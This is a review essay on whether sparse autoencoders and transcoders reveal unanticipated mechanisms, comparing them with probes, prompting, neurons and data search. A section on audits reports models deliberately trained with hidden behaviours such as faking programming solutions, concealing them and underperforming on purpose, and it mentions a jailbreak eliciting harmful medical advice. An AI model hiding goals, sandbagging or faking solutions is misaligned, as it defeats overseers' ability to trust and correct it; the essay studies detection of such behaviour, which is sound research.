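The finding is a surprising detail with good support in one small model. Researchers knew about a position signal but had not connected it to the word "and". The dictionary may have saved little time, though, because the sentence is short enough that someone could have replaced each word in turn, patched in the results, and quickly found the role of "and". Kissane and colleagues thank Keith Wynroe, who had independently made related observations, and note that Ge and colleagues also found latents for "and" in this task. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) instead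 uses attention scores to identify the signals that pass between heads in the same circuit.

Kissane and colleagues also studied two heads in layer 5 that seemed redundant. Both are induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The top latents for one head mostly involved longer repeats, in which at least two tokens match. They again checked this without the SAE, using random sequences that repeat. As the match grew longer, that head's average attention to the correct token rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7, while the other head was already at 0.7 for short matches. In real text, when they corrupted all but the last matching token, the first head's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second's stayed at 0.43.

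Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already described long matches in a two-layer model, but both heads used them there. The new finding is the division of labour between the two heads in GPT-2. Anyone who thought the heads might differ would also have found it by plotting attention against match length.

### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 whose neurons researchers have examined in unusual detail. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one layer that respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. They drew artificial curves at every angle and plotted how strongly each neuron responded. The plot had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They thought "double curve" neurons in the same layer partly explained the gaps, because these neurons respond to curves in two orientations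 and help to fill them.

So the missing curve detectors had been documented four years before anyone found them with a dictionary. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on the same part of the network and repeated the test with artificial curves. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves that those neurons did not cover.

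Gorton also split one of the double-curve neurons into mainly three latents, one for each of its two curves and a third that responded to both. Suspecting that the third was a failure of the SAE, Gorton trained two more SAEs with a heavier sparsity penalty. The peak activity of the double-curve latent fell, and that of the single-curve latents rose. This fits the idea that the neuron combines two separate features, but the researcher chooses the size of the penalty, so the trend can't show which description the network uses. Gorton's evidence also covers only what the latents respond to, not what later layers do with them.

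The new curve detectors confirmed what could already be expected, because a network that detects curves at most angles probably detects them at the rest. The 2020 plot showed which angles were missing. Researchers could have found a direction for a missing angle without a dictionary, by drawing curves at that angle and averaging the layer's response. The SAE's advantage was that it found other features at the same time. For example, it separated a general boundary detector from a detector for boundaries with fur on one side, which the closest neuron had mixed together.

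A result in the appendix is more surprising. This layer has several branches, which use filters of different sizes. Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay within the branch that suited it best, so the main SAE covered only the 5×5 branch. When Gorton trained an SAE on all the branches together, no latent lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated had about 80% of its positively weighted neurons there, and many others seemed to be spread out. Gorton writes that this sharing was much more significant than "our intuition suggested". This is a modest detail about one network, but few findings in this field contradict an expectation that the researcher had already acted on.

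### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

DINOv2 is a vision model that learned from a huge collection of images without labels. It divides an image into patches and holds a list of activations for each, much as a language model does for tokens. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on it, with about eight active per patch. To find out which latents matter for recognising objects, they took a linear classifier that works from DINOv2's activations and calculated:

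importance of latent i for a class = average strength of i × (dᵢ · w)

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction and w is the classifier's list of weights for that class.

Oddly, for several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important latents was active across much of the picture but not on the animal. The latent stopped activating when Fel and colleagues masked the animal and left the background in place, so it was not simply detecting background. They call such latents "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a kind of learned negation, meaning roughly that the object is in the picture but not in this patch.

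Nobody seems to have proposed such features beforehand. The class labels named animals, and the odd pattern was discovered by looking at the latents. The pattern also matters in practice, because a heatmap of where the latent is active would suggest that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them, when the signal depends on the rabbit.

The masking test shows that patches away from the rabbit contain information about it, which is not strange, since attention lets every patch take in information from the others. The surprising part is that the general rabbit latent is inactive on the rabbit itself, but this may come from the SAE rather than from DINOv2. Every patch, on and off the animal, may carry a signal for "rabbit in this picture". With only about eight latents per patch, the SAE might describe the rabbit's own patches with latents for ears and fur that already include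 this signal, and use the general latent only elsewhere.

Researchers could check by measuring activations along the latent's direction without the sparsity limit. If the value is just as high on the rabbit as around it, there is no negation. Comparing mean activations for background patches from the same images with and without the animal should also recover the off-object signal, though researchers would first have to think of looking there. The Elsewhere features remain unsettled on the present evidence, but they are the best candidate for a genuine surprise among the vision results.

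DINOv2 also has tokens that don't belong to any patch. The version Fel and colleagues used has one class token and four "registers", all meant for processing the image as a whole. They found only one latent that was active exclusively on the class token, but hundreds that were active exclusively on the registers, where they responded to things like motion blur, lighting and lens effects. The registers were designed to hold global information, but the uneven split and the variety of what they hold are surprising details.

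### Protein features and gaps in databases

A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein's sequence. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of one such model, ESM-2, expanding each layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 latents. They checked the latents and neurons against annotations in Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed proteins. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons. Latents from SAEs trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights matched individual amino acids but none of the annotated biological concepts.

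A match here means an F1 score above 0.5, where:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Simon and Zou count precision by amino acid but recall by domain, a functional region that can be hundreds of amino acids long. One latent fires on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the amino acids in those domains, so its F1 would be 0.02 if recall were also counted by amino acid. Counted by domain, its recall and F1 are both 1. This is a sensible choice, since a marker doesn't have to cover the whole region, but it makes matching easier because a latent can match a domain while marking very little of it. The matches can also only confirm known concepts, because the concepts come from the database.

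The mismatches are more interesting because some of them exposed missing labels in Swiss-Prot. One latent fires on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a known motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the corresponding label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou checked the exception in another database, InterPro, and found that it lists a Nudix motif in that protein. The same thing happened with a latent for a domain called peptidase S1. Neither finding was new to biology, and comparing the two databases would have revealed both omissions without any model.

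A third latent may reveal something new. It activates next to where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Most of the proteins that activate it have no annotated binding sites, so Simon and Zou propose sites by analogy with a protein whose sites are annotated. They note that these proposals still need validation, so the claims about the proteins are unsettled even if the latent describes ESM-2 well.

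Researchers can also get such leads from a protein model without a dictionary. *From conservation scores to language models*, an overview of machine learning for genetic variants, reports that up to 51% of the attention in some heads goes to binding sites, compared with a background rate of 4.8%. Researchers need labelled binding sites to find such a head, but they could then use it to look for unlabelled ones.

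Unsupervised search is easier to justify where labels are scarce. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of short functional motifs had only about 350 entries as of 2025, and that methods trained on such lists inherit their biases. It is hard to know which latents deserve a biologist's time. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) screen latents against more than 20 sources of annotations and compare the local structure of the proteins the latents highlight. Such checks can show that a supposed discovery is already known, as a check against InterPro did for the Nudix box.

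Genome models need the same screening. Peng and colleagues cite work by Brixi and colleagues, who developed the genome model Evo 2, as an example of SAEs applied to biology. If a latent fires on a stretch of DNA with no annotation, the first step is to check whether another database explains it. The next is to alter the DNA in a cell and test whether the predicted function changes. Steering the model can't replace this experiment because it shows only what the model predicts.

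Nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, offer a more direct test because their stability can be measured by the temperature at which they unfold. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes a dictionary for a model trained to predict this temperature. Some latents associated with high temperatures pick out known stabilisers, such as disulfide bonds. Others pick out amino acids that nobody had characterised, which the study calls candidates. Finding known stabilisers makes the candidates more credible, but an amino acid can also be associated with stability merely because the stable nanobodies in the data are closely related. A laboratory could check by replacing each candidate and measuring the unfolding temperature again, then doing the same for amino acids chosen without the dictionary.

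## Finding the same things with probes, prompts, neurons and data search

Several groups studied planned rhymes with simpler tools, but only after the work on Haiku was public. In a fairer comparison, researchers would apply a dictionary and other methods to the same question without knowing the answer beforehand. A few studies have done this, but mostly to find patterns in text or behaviours that someone had planted in a model, rather than mechanisms.

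### Hypotheses about headlines, speeches and reviews

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed of these comparisons in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, the study of headlines that Peng and colleagues rely on. They looked for what predicts three outcomes: which of two headlines for the same article gets more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gives, and which party a speaker in Congress belongs to.

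Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model produces to summarise each text. They train a small SAE on these lists, then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents. The regression includes a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, which they adjust until exactly 20 latents remain. For each of these, GPT-4o compares texts that activate the latent strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and its description of the difference serves as a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome.

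A description never matches its latent perfectly, so Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much predictive power it can lose. S(Z) is the gap in average outcome between texts that activate the latent and texts that don't. S(Ẑ) is the same gap for texts that fit the description and texts that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1:

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Z = 0), P(Ẑ = 0))

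Suppose a latent is active in 5% of headlines, and those headlines win 30 percentage points more often than the rest. If the description has a precision and recall of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, so headlines that fit the description must win at least 19 points more often than those that don't. With a precision and recall of 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.42, which is larger than the 30-point difference, so headlines that fit the description might not win more often at all.

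The three main rivals were BERTopic, NLParam and HypoGeniC. BERTopic is a topic model, which groups similar texts. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units. HypoGeniC, the prompting method, gives a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses, then asks again using the examples that the first ones got wrong. Every method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. Movva and colleagues put each method's 20 hypotheses in one regression on new texts and counted those that predicted the outcome at a significance threshold of 0.0025 (0.05/20).

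| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total (of 60) | Time and cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | 15 hours, $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 10 hours, $11.02 |

A varied list scores higher on this count, and the methods differed less in how well they predicted outcomes. On headlines, the AUC (the chance of ranking a random winner above a random loser) was 0.69 for HypotheSAEs and 0.66 for NLParam. On reviews, the prompting method predicted slightly better than the SAE, but some of its hypotheses, such as that the reviewer expresses disappointment, nearly restate the rating.

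Other methods also found the dictionary's most memorable results. NLParam found that surprise attracts clicks, and both NLParam and HypoGeniC found that rhetorical questions reduce them. Only the SAE's list included the findings that headlines about the environment or collective responsibility get fewer clicks.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with n-grams, or short sequences of words. Gentzkow and colleagues had earlier listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses from the SAE raised this to 0.74. One reason is that counting a phrase like "oil companies" doesn't show what the speaker thinks of them, while the corresponding hypothesis specifies that the speaker criticizes them.

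The prompting method was handicapped by running on GPT-4o-mini, while the stronger GPT-4o named the SAE's latents. On speeches and reviews, HypoGeniC and NLParam also learned from at most 20,000 texts, because using more would have cost too much, while the SAE used 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. But the SAE's lead was largest on headlines, where all the methods had the full training set. The age of the models is a more serious concern. Movva and colleagues attribute the weakness of prompting partly to the model's ability to take in only a few examples at a time, and later models can take in far more.

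### Comparing what models write

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a public SAE to analyse texts that language models write or learn from. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded how strongly it activated each of the SAE's 65,536 latents. To compare two models' answers, they looked for latents active in many of one model's answers and few of the other's. A language model then used the top latents to write at most ten hypotheses about how the answers differed.

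For the baselines, a language model compared pairs of answers directly, then summarised or clustered the differences. Another model checked every answer for each proposed property. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. For example, Jiang and colleagues used the SAE to find that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. This advantage may depend on the baseline. A 2026 paper by Kempf and colleagues is titled *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing* (cited in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

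The dictionary's advantage is easier to understand when the question concerns pairs of properties. With 65,536 latents there are about 2.1 billion pairs, too many to ask a language model about one by one, but a computer can quickly count how often two latents occur in the same text. Jiang and colleagues score each pair by

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

where p(i) is the share of texts that activate latent i and p(i, j) the share that activate both. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each is active in 10 of 1,000 texts and 8 texts activate both, it is log(80)/log(125), or 0.91. The researchers keep high-scoring pairs whose labels have different meanings, so that "dog" and "pet" don't fill the list.

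To test this, they hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, and others explained the rules of baseball in slang. The SAE method recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts at once found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

They then searched 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an open language model. Latents for maths, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts co-occurred with a latent for hope in the answers, because many answers to maths problems included "I hope it is correct". The language model baseline missed this. Tulu had learned to add the phrase, and did so even for some coding problems that had several parts and involved a character. The Tulu paper had already published the formatting instruction that produced the phrase, and counting common phrases in the answers would probably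 have found it too.

Like the findings about headlines, these are discoveries about text, because Llama's SAE describes Grok-4's answers without any access to Grok-4's activations. It can provide evidence that Grok-4 tends to clarify a question, but not about the computation that produces this behavior. Success at this task therefore doesn't establish that dictionaries are good at finding mechanisms, and doing worse than prompting wouldn't count against them. Prompting may be much less effective for questions about a model's internals, because a language model can read headlines as easily as a person can but can't read raw activations.

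### Planted behaviours and secret words

Audits come closer to answering that question. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to programming problems. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it or with conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

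An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second language model to write many openings for the audited model to continue outside the chat format. Similar tools reached 53.2% by sampling the user's side of the conversation and 51.6% by supplying the first words of an answer. The SAE gave little benefit with any of the training methods.

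The SAE did help in one case, where the model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because it could tell what to ask about from latents for regulation and criticism of governments. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when the model was given first words or plain-text openings, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

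The agent caused some of the failures. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed it up. The SAE tool also recorded activations on only 50 generic prompts, so it could reveal a behaviour only if related latents were active even when the behaviour was irrelevant. The features for reward-model biases in Anthropic's audited model were active in such cases, but there is no reason to expect this in general.

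Prompting isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which human teams without access to the models' internals couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming. They also cite work by Minder and colleagues, in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning, which doesn't require a dictionary, inferred the subject of the training data much better than prompting did.

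The same is true of some work on secret words. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a word without saying it. While one such model was writing its hints, the logit lens revealed the word "smile" in its later layers, around 30 to 37. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues gave an auditing model either tokens read from the activations or descriptions of SAE features. Both helped it find the secret, but the tokens helped more. This makes sense when the secret is a single word, since a feature description usually covers a whole class of texts.

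Cywiński and colleagues also found that examining a model's internals works less well when an auditor asks for the secret directly, because the model can refuse without using the secret. They warn that the way researchers train models to keep secrets can leave the secret unusually visible in the activations, which makes these techniques seem better than they are.

### Circuits in ordinary neurons

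*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct alternative to attribution graphs. It traces circuits through a model's own neurons, without a dictionary. Researchers had mostly assumed that this would require far too many neurons.

An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the output. One of the two changes Arora and colleagues made was to use the activations instead, which made circuits about 100 times smaller.

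The other change was a better way to estimate how much each neuron matters:

score = the neuron's activation × the effect of a small change in it on the chosen output

They calculate this in a simplified copy of the model with its attention patterns and other nonlinear steps frozen, much as in an attribution graph. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two quantities, and the usual calculation credits the full product to both. If the quantities are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, but the credit adds up to 12. Halving the credit at every such multiplication corrects the total.

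They first tested this on grammar in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages and measured:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit alone − preference with everything averaged) / (normal preference − preference with everything averaged)

About 200 neurons were enough for a score close to 1, and averaging just those neurons removed nearly all the preference. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller for the same performance.

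They then repeated three of Lindsey and colleagues' transcoder studies. On a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as the transcoder features. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other states' capitals. For most of their 50 questions about capitals, changing the strength of a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead.

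The case study on addition found neurons that affect the answer only when the sum ends in a particular digit. The case study on antonyms in nine languages found separate neurons for the language, for concepts such as "hot", and for scales such as temperature, but found no single neuron for the idea of an opposite. None of the case studies covers planned rhymes or the refusal to answer questions about unknown people.

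This is good confirmation, especially since it comes from a different model. It is much weaker evidence that researchers would have discovered the mechanisms by studying neurons. The researchers knew the six groups before they chose the 23 neurons, and they found the addition and antonym neurons by labelling each prompt with the property they were looking for. The neurons' automatic descriptions would have been little help. For example, the best neuron for sums ending in 1 had a description about the word "and" before lists.

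One more suggestive description is of a neuron that responds to sums ending in 7 and to years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents. The neuron resembles the Haiku features that helped to date journal articles, and someone reading its description might have wondered whether the model reuses its arithmetic. But the neuron may simply promote the digit 7, regardless of why the model predicts it.

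*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later grouped the neurons automatically. It records which words in the prompt drive each neuron and which answers the neuron promotes, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. It combines the two similarities using the harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but promote different answers.

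A language model then describes each group. For the capitals task, these descriptions predicted which words drive a group about as well as human-written ones, and were better at predicting the group's effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues also found groups of neurons behind a known jailbreak that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice, and could use them to steer the model. So neurons can also suggest new explanations, at least for a behaviour that researchers have already noticed.

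### Searching a thousand graphs

Automatic labelling also lets researchers search for mechanisms without choosing a behaviour first. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) presents a simple way to do this for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini describes each transcoder feature in a graph from the texts that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for a larger one, while a researcher would need one to two hours.

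In a test on 100 questions that need an intermediate step, such as finding the state before its capital, the method found a group of features for that step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the features were present but the method missed them, and in the third they weren't in the graph. The method did worse on arithmetic, where the descriptions were too coarse to show the known structure.

For the open-ended search, Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers read the ten rated highest and judged two worth presenting. Labelling all 1,000 graphs cost about $50 and would have taken at least 1,000 hours by hand.

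In one of the two cases, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". River features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, but it may just have recognised the kind of passage in which "North Fork" appears. The researchers could suppress the river features and see whether the model still writes about a river.

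The other text ended with "the Academy Award for Best", and the graph had separate groups for several award categories, as if the model were processing them all in parallel. Neither example would have surprised readers who knew about the "rabbit" and "habit" example.

Two out of 1,000 isn't an estimate of how common interesting mechanisms are, because nobody read the 990 graphs that GPT-5.4 rejected. Reading a random 100 of them would allow a better estimate. If none were interesting, then probably less than 3% of the rejected graphs are, or about 30 at most. The search also used the researchers' own criteria, so it could easily have rejected a mechanism that didn't fit their idea of interesting.

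Other automatic methods are more reliable but less open-ended. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) have a language model pick out the main concepts in a prompt and write a few new prompts about them. They then group features by how the features respond to these prompts. They tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin, which worked for 40 of 49 states. Groups labelled by people worked for 38, the most influential features in the graph for 6, and random features for none. These rates are somewhat inflated because they tried several combinations and strengths for each state. The method finds features for concepts that are already in the prompt or the answer, so it is better suited to confirming a mechanism than to proposing an unexpected one.

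### What each method offers

The table compares the methods on the evidence so far.

| Method | What it can confirm | What it can propose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and differences in means | That activations track a named property, or that a direction affects behaviour | Little beyond the chosen property | Labelled examples |
| Prompting and sampling | What the model does | Hidden behaviours and goals, but seldom internal steps | Many varied prompts, with no access to internals |
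| Neurons | That particular neurons contribute to an answer | Parts of a circuit, if their descriptions are informative | Hundreds of neurons to sort for each prompt |
| Data search | That training data or outputs contain a pattern | Sources of a behaviour, and differences between models | Access to the data; from $0.19 for a topic model of the speeches |
| Sparse dictionaries | That a feature affects the answer, if tests in the original model agree | Concepts and intermediate steps that nobody has labelled | About $1 for a small SAE on the speeches, but days on an expensive processor for a modest cross-layer transcoder |

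### A fair test

None of these contests can settle whether dictionaries reveal mechanisms that nobody anticipated. The text studies aren't about mechanisms, and in an audit the people who planted the behaviour know the answer. A better test would use a newly released open model and a list of its puzzling behaviours that nobody trained into it on purpose, so that neither researchers nor AI agents could look up the answers.

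Before anyone looked inside the model, interpretability researchers would record forecasts of the kind described earlier, and an organiser would seal them until the end. Separate teams would then investigate the same behaviours with the same time and computing budget. All teams could use prompts, probes, neurons, patching and any public training data, but only a randomly chosen half would also have a dictionary. Teams shouldn't swap halfway through, because those that started with a dictionary would still know what they had learned from it.

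Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but the result is useful for many questions, so the organiser should report the results both with and without training counted in the compute budget. Teams without a dictionary could use the compute they save on training to run more experiments.

Each team would submit a short, ranked list of mechanisms and record when it thought of each one. Judges who didn't know which tools the team had used would turn the lists into predictions about new prompts and interventions. A separate group would test the predictions in the original model, without relying on the dictionary's reconstruction. Planting a few behaviours with known answers among the natural ones would show whether the teams were competent and the judges consistent.

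If teams succeeded 30% of the time without a dictionary and 50% with one, the test would need about 93 independent attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeated attempts at one behaviour aren't independent, so the test would have to include many behaviours. That would be a lot of work for human teams, who can attempt each behaviour only once. AI agents can easily repeat the task, but AuditBench suggests that they may fail to use a good clue, so it would be best to test both humans and agents.

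The most informative cases would be mechanisms that the forecasters had thought unlikely but that later tests supported. If only the teams with a dictionary proposed them, and did so repeatedly, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If the other teams found them just as often but more slowly, the dictionary would have saved time but revealed nothing that those teams couldn't find without it.

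## Known concepts that dictionaries failed to recover

Researchers can't list the mechanisms a dictionary has missed if no other method has found them, but they can check whether it recovers concepts they already know the model represents. If a simple probe can read a property from the activations and the dictionary has no latent for it, the dictionary has probably missed less familiar properties too. Such misses are the only direct evidence of how much a dictionary may leave out. However, the best-known tests on known concepts measured whether latents make better classifiers than simpler methods do, which is a slightly different question.

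### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained five kinds of classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they trained a logistic regression on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

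They hoped that this restriction would help when the data were poor. A probe that uses thousands of raw numbers can easily fit chance patterns in a small dataset, while a probe that uses a few meaningful latents is less able to. They therefore tested probes with tiny training sets, lopsided classes, wrong labels and test texts that differed from the training texts.

In the main comparison, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when SAE probes were available, and average performance on new texts was slightly lower than without that option. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the harder conditions either, and they often performed worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar kinds of text.

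Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes did slightly better than baselines on a single dataset when the probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token and on 19.6% when they used the whole text this way. But the 19.6% fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens.

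A low win rate doesn't mean that the concepts were missing. If a latent scores 0.95 and a probe scores 0.97, the latent loses but has still captured the concept. The individual failures are more informative. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was therefore narrower than its description suggests.

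### Concepts from the dictionary's own labels

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering on sets of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept, along with misleading ones that used a related word in a different sense. The average AUCs for detection were:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
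| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Best SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent whose description named the concept | 0.695 |

The last result is very poor for SAEs, mostly because the descriptions pointed to the wrong latents. The two SAE rows come from the same dictionaries, and when Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used labelled examples to choose a latent, they closed about 90% of the gap to the best method. They attribute at least part of the poor performance to automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings.

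AxBench also can't show how many concepts a dictionary lacks, because Wu and colleagues took the concepts from a public list of descriptions of the SAEs' latents. A concept that no latent seemed to represent would not be on that list.

Bad descriptions still hinder discovery. Someone who already has a concept in mind can use labelled examples to find its latent, but someone looking for ideas has only the descriptions and the activating texts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone skimming descriptions for anything about countries would have missed it.

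Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give further evidence that useful latents can go unnoticed. They matched latents to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the latents with the strongest effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On AxBench, steering with these latents worked nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. This partly rebuts the earlier steering results, but people must supply the tags, so the method doesn't make the dictionary better at suggesting concepts that nobody has named.

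### Harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied one concept that matters in practice, whether a user is asking for something harmful. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as telling the model to play a role. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks and innocuous versions.

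A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No probe on a single latent could fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents fit them and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected a few meaningful latents to carry over to new situations better than a dense probe would. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

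They suggest several explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE might have learned the right concepts badly. The dictionary might lack some of the necessary directions. It might also represent misleading patterns as well as it represents the real signal, so that training a sparse probe would not particularly favor the signal.

To help separate these possibilities, the researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which uses every active latent. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUC was only 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. So the SAE had lost information about harmful intent that a probe needs to generalise, though this result doesn't show whether a whole concept was missing or many small pieces of it were.

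Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of this result, which they call disheartening but not enough by itself to make them change direction. They also cite other groups' failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and note that the few clear successes against good baselines came mostly from niche or contrived tasks.

### Tests with a known answer

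If a dictionary has no latent for harmful intent, the model might simply not use our concept of harmful intent. To rule out this kind of explanation, researchers have looked for cases where they know more about what a good dictionary should contain.

Board games are one such case. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses two small language models that learned chess and Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. The chess model makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, and probes can read the state of the board from both models' activations. Researchers therefore know which facts to look for in an SAE's latents. In Othello, each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty, which gives 192 simple facts about individual squares. If a probe can read one of these facts but no latent tracks it, the SAE has missed something that the model represents.

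But an Othello position is hard to describe sparsely, because exactly 64 of those 192 facts are true at any moment. Even if a model treats empty squares as the default and represents only the discs, it has more to represent as the board fills up. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionary features are far denser in an Othello model than in language models. In some late layers, nearly 128 features are active at once, about as many as the model has dimensions. A method that assumes few active features may therefore fail on Othello for reasons that don't apply to ordinary text, where most concepts are absent most of the time.

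Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference dictionary for real language instead. They used the task in which GPT-2 has to work out that John gave the milk to Mary. For each value of the three properties known to matter, they calculated a direction from labelled prompts:

direction for "Mary is the answer" = average activation when Mary is the answer − average activation over all prompts

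The other two properties are the repeated name and which of the two names comes first. The activation for any prompt is approximately the overall average plus the three directions that match the prompt's properties. To change the answer from Mary to Alex, the researchers subtracted Mary's direction and added Alex's. They then checked whether SAE latents allowed equally precise edits.

SAEs did well on this task. Both SAEs trained on the task and SAEs trained on general web text contained interpretable latents for it, and some of the task-specific SAEs could edit the properties about as effectively as the reference dictionary. The main flaw was over-splitting, in which an SAE spreads what seems like a single concept over many latents. The result is encouraging, but finding such latents is much easier when an SAE is trained on the task itself than in open-ended exploration, where nobody knows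 which task to train on.

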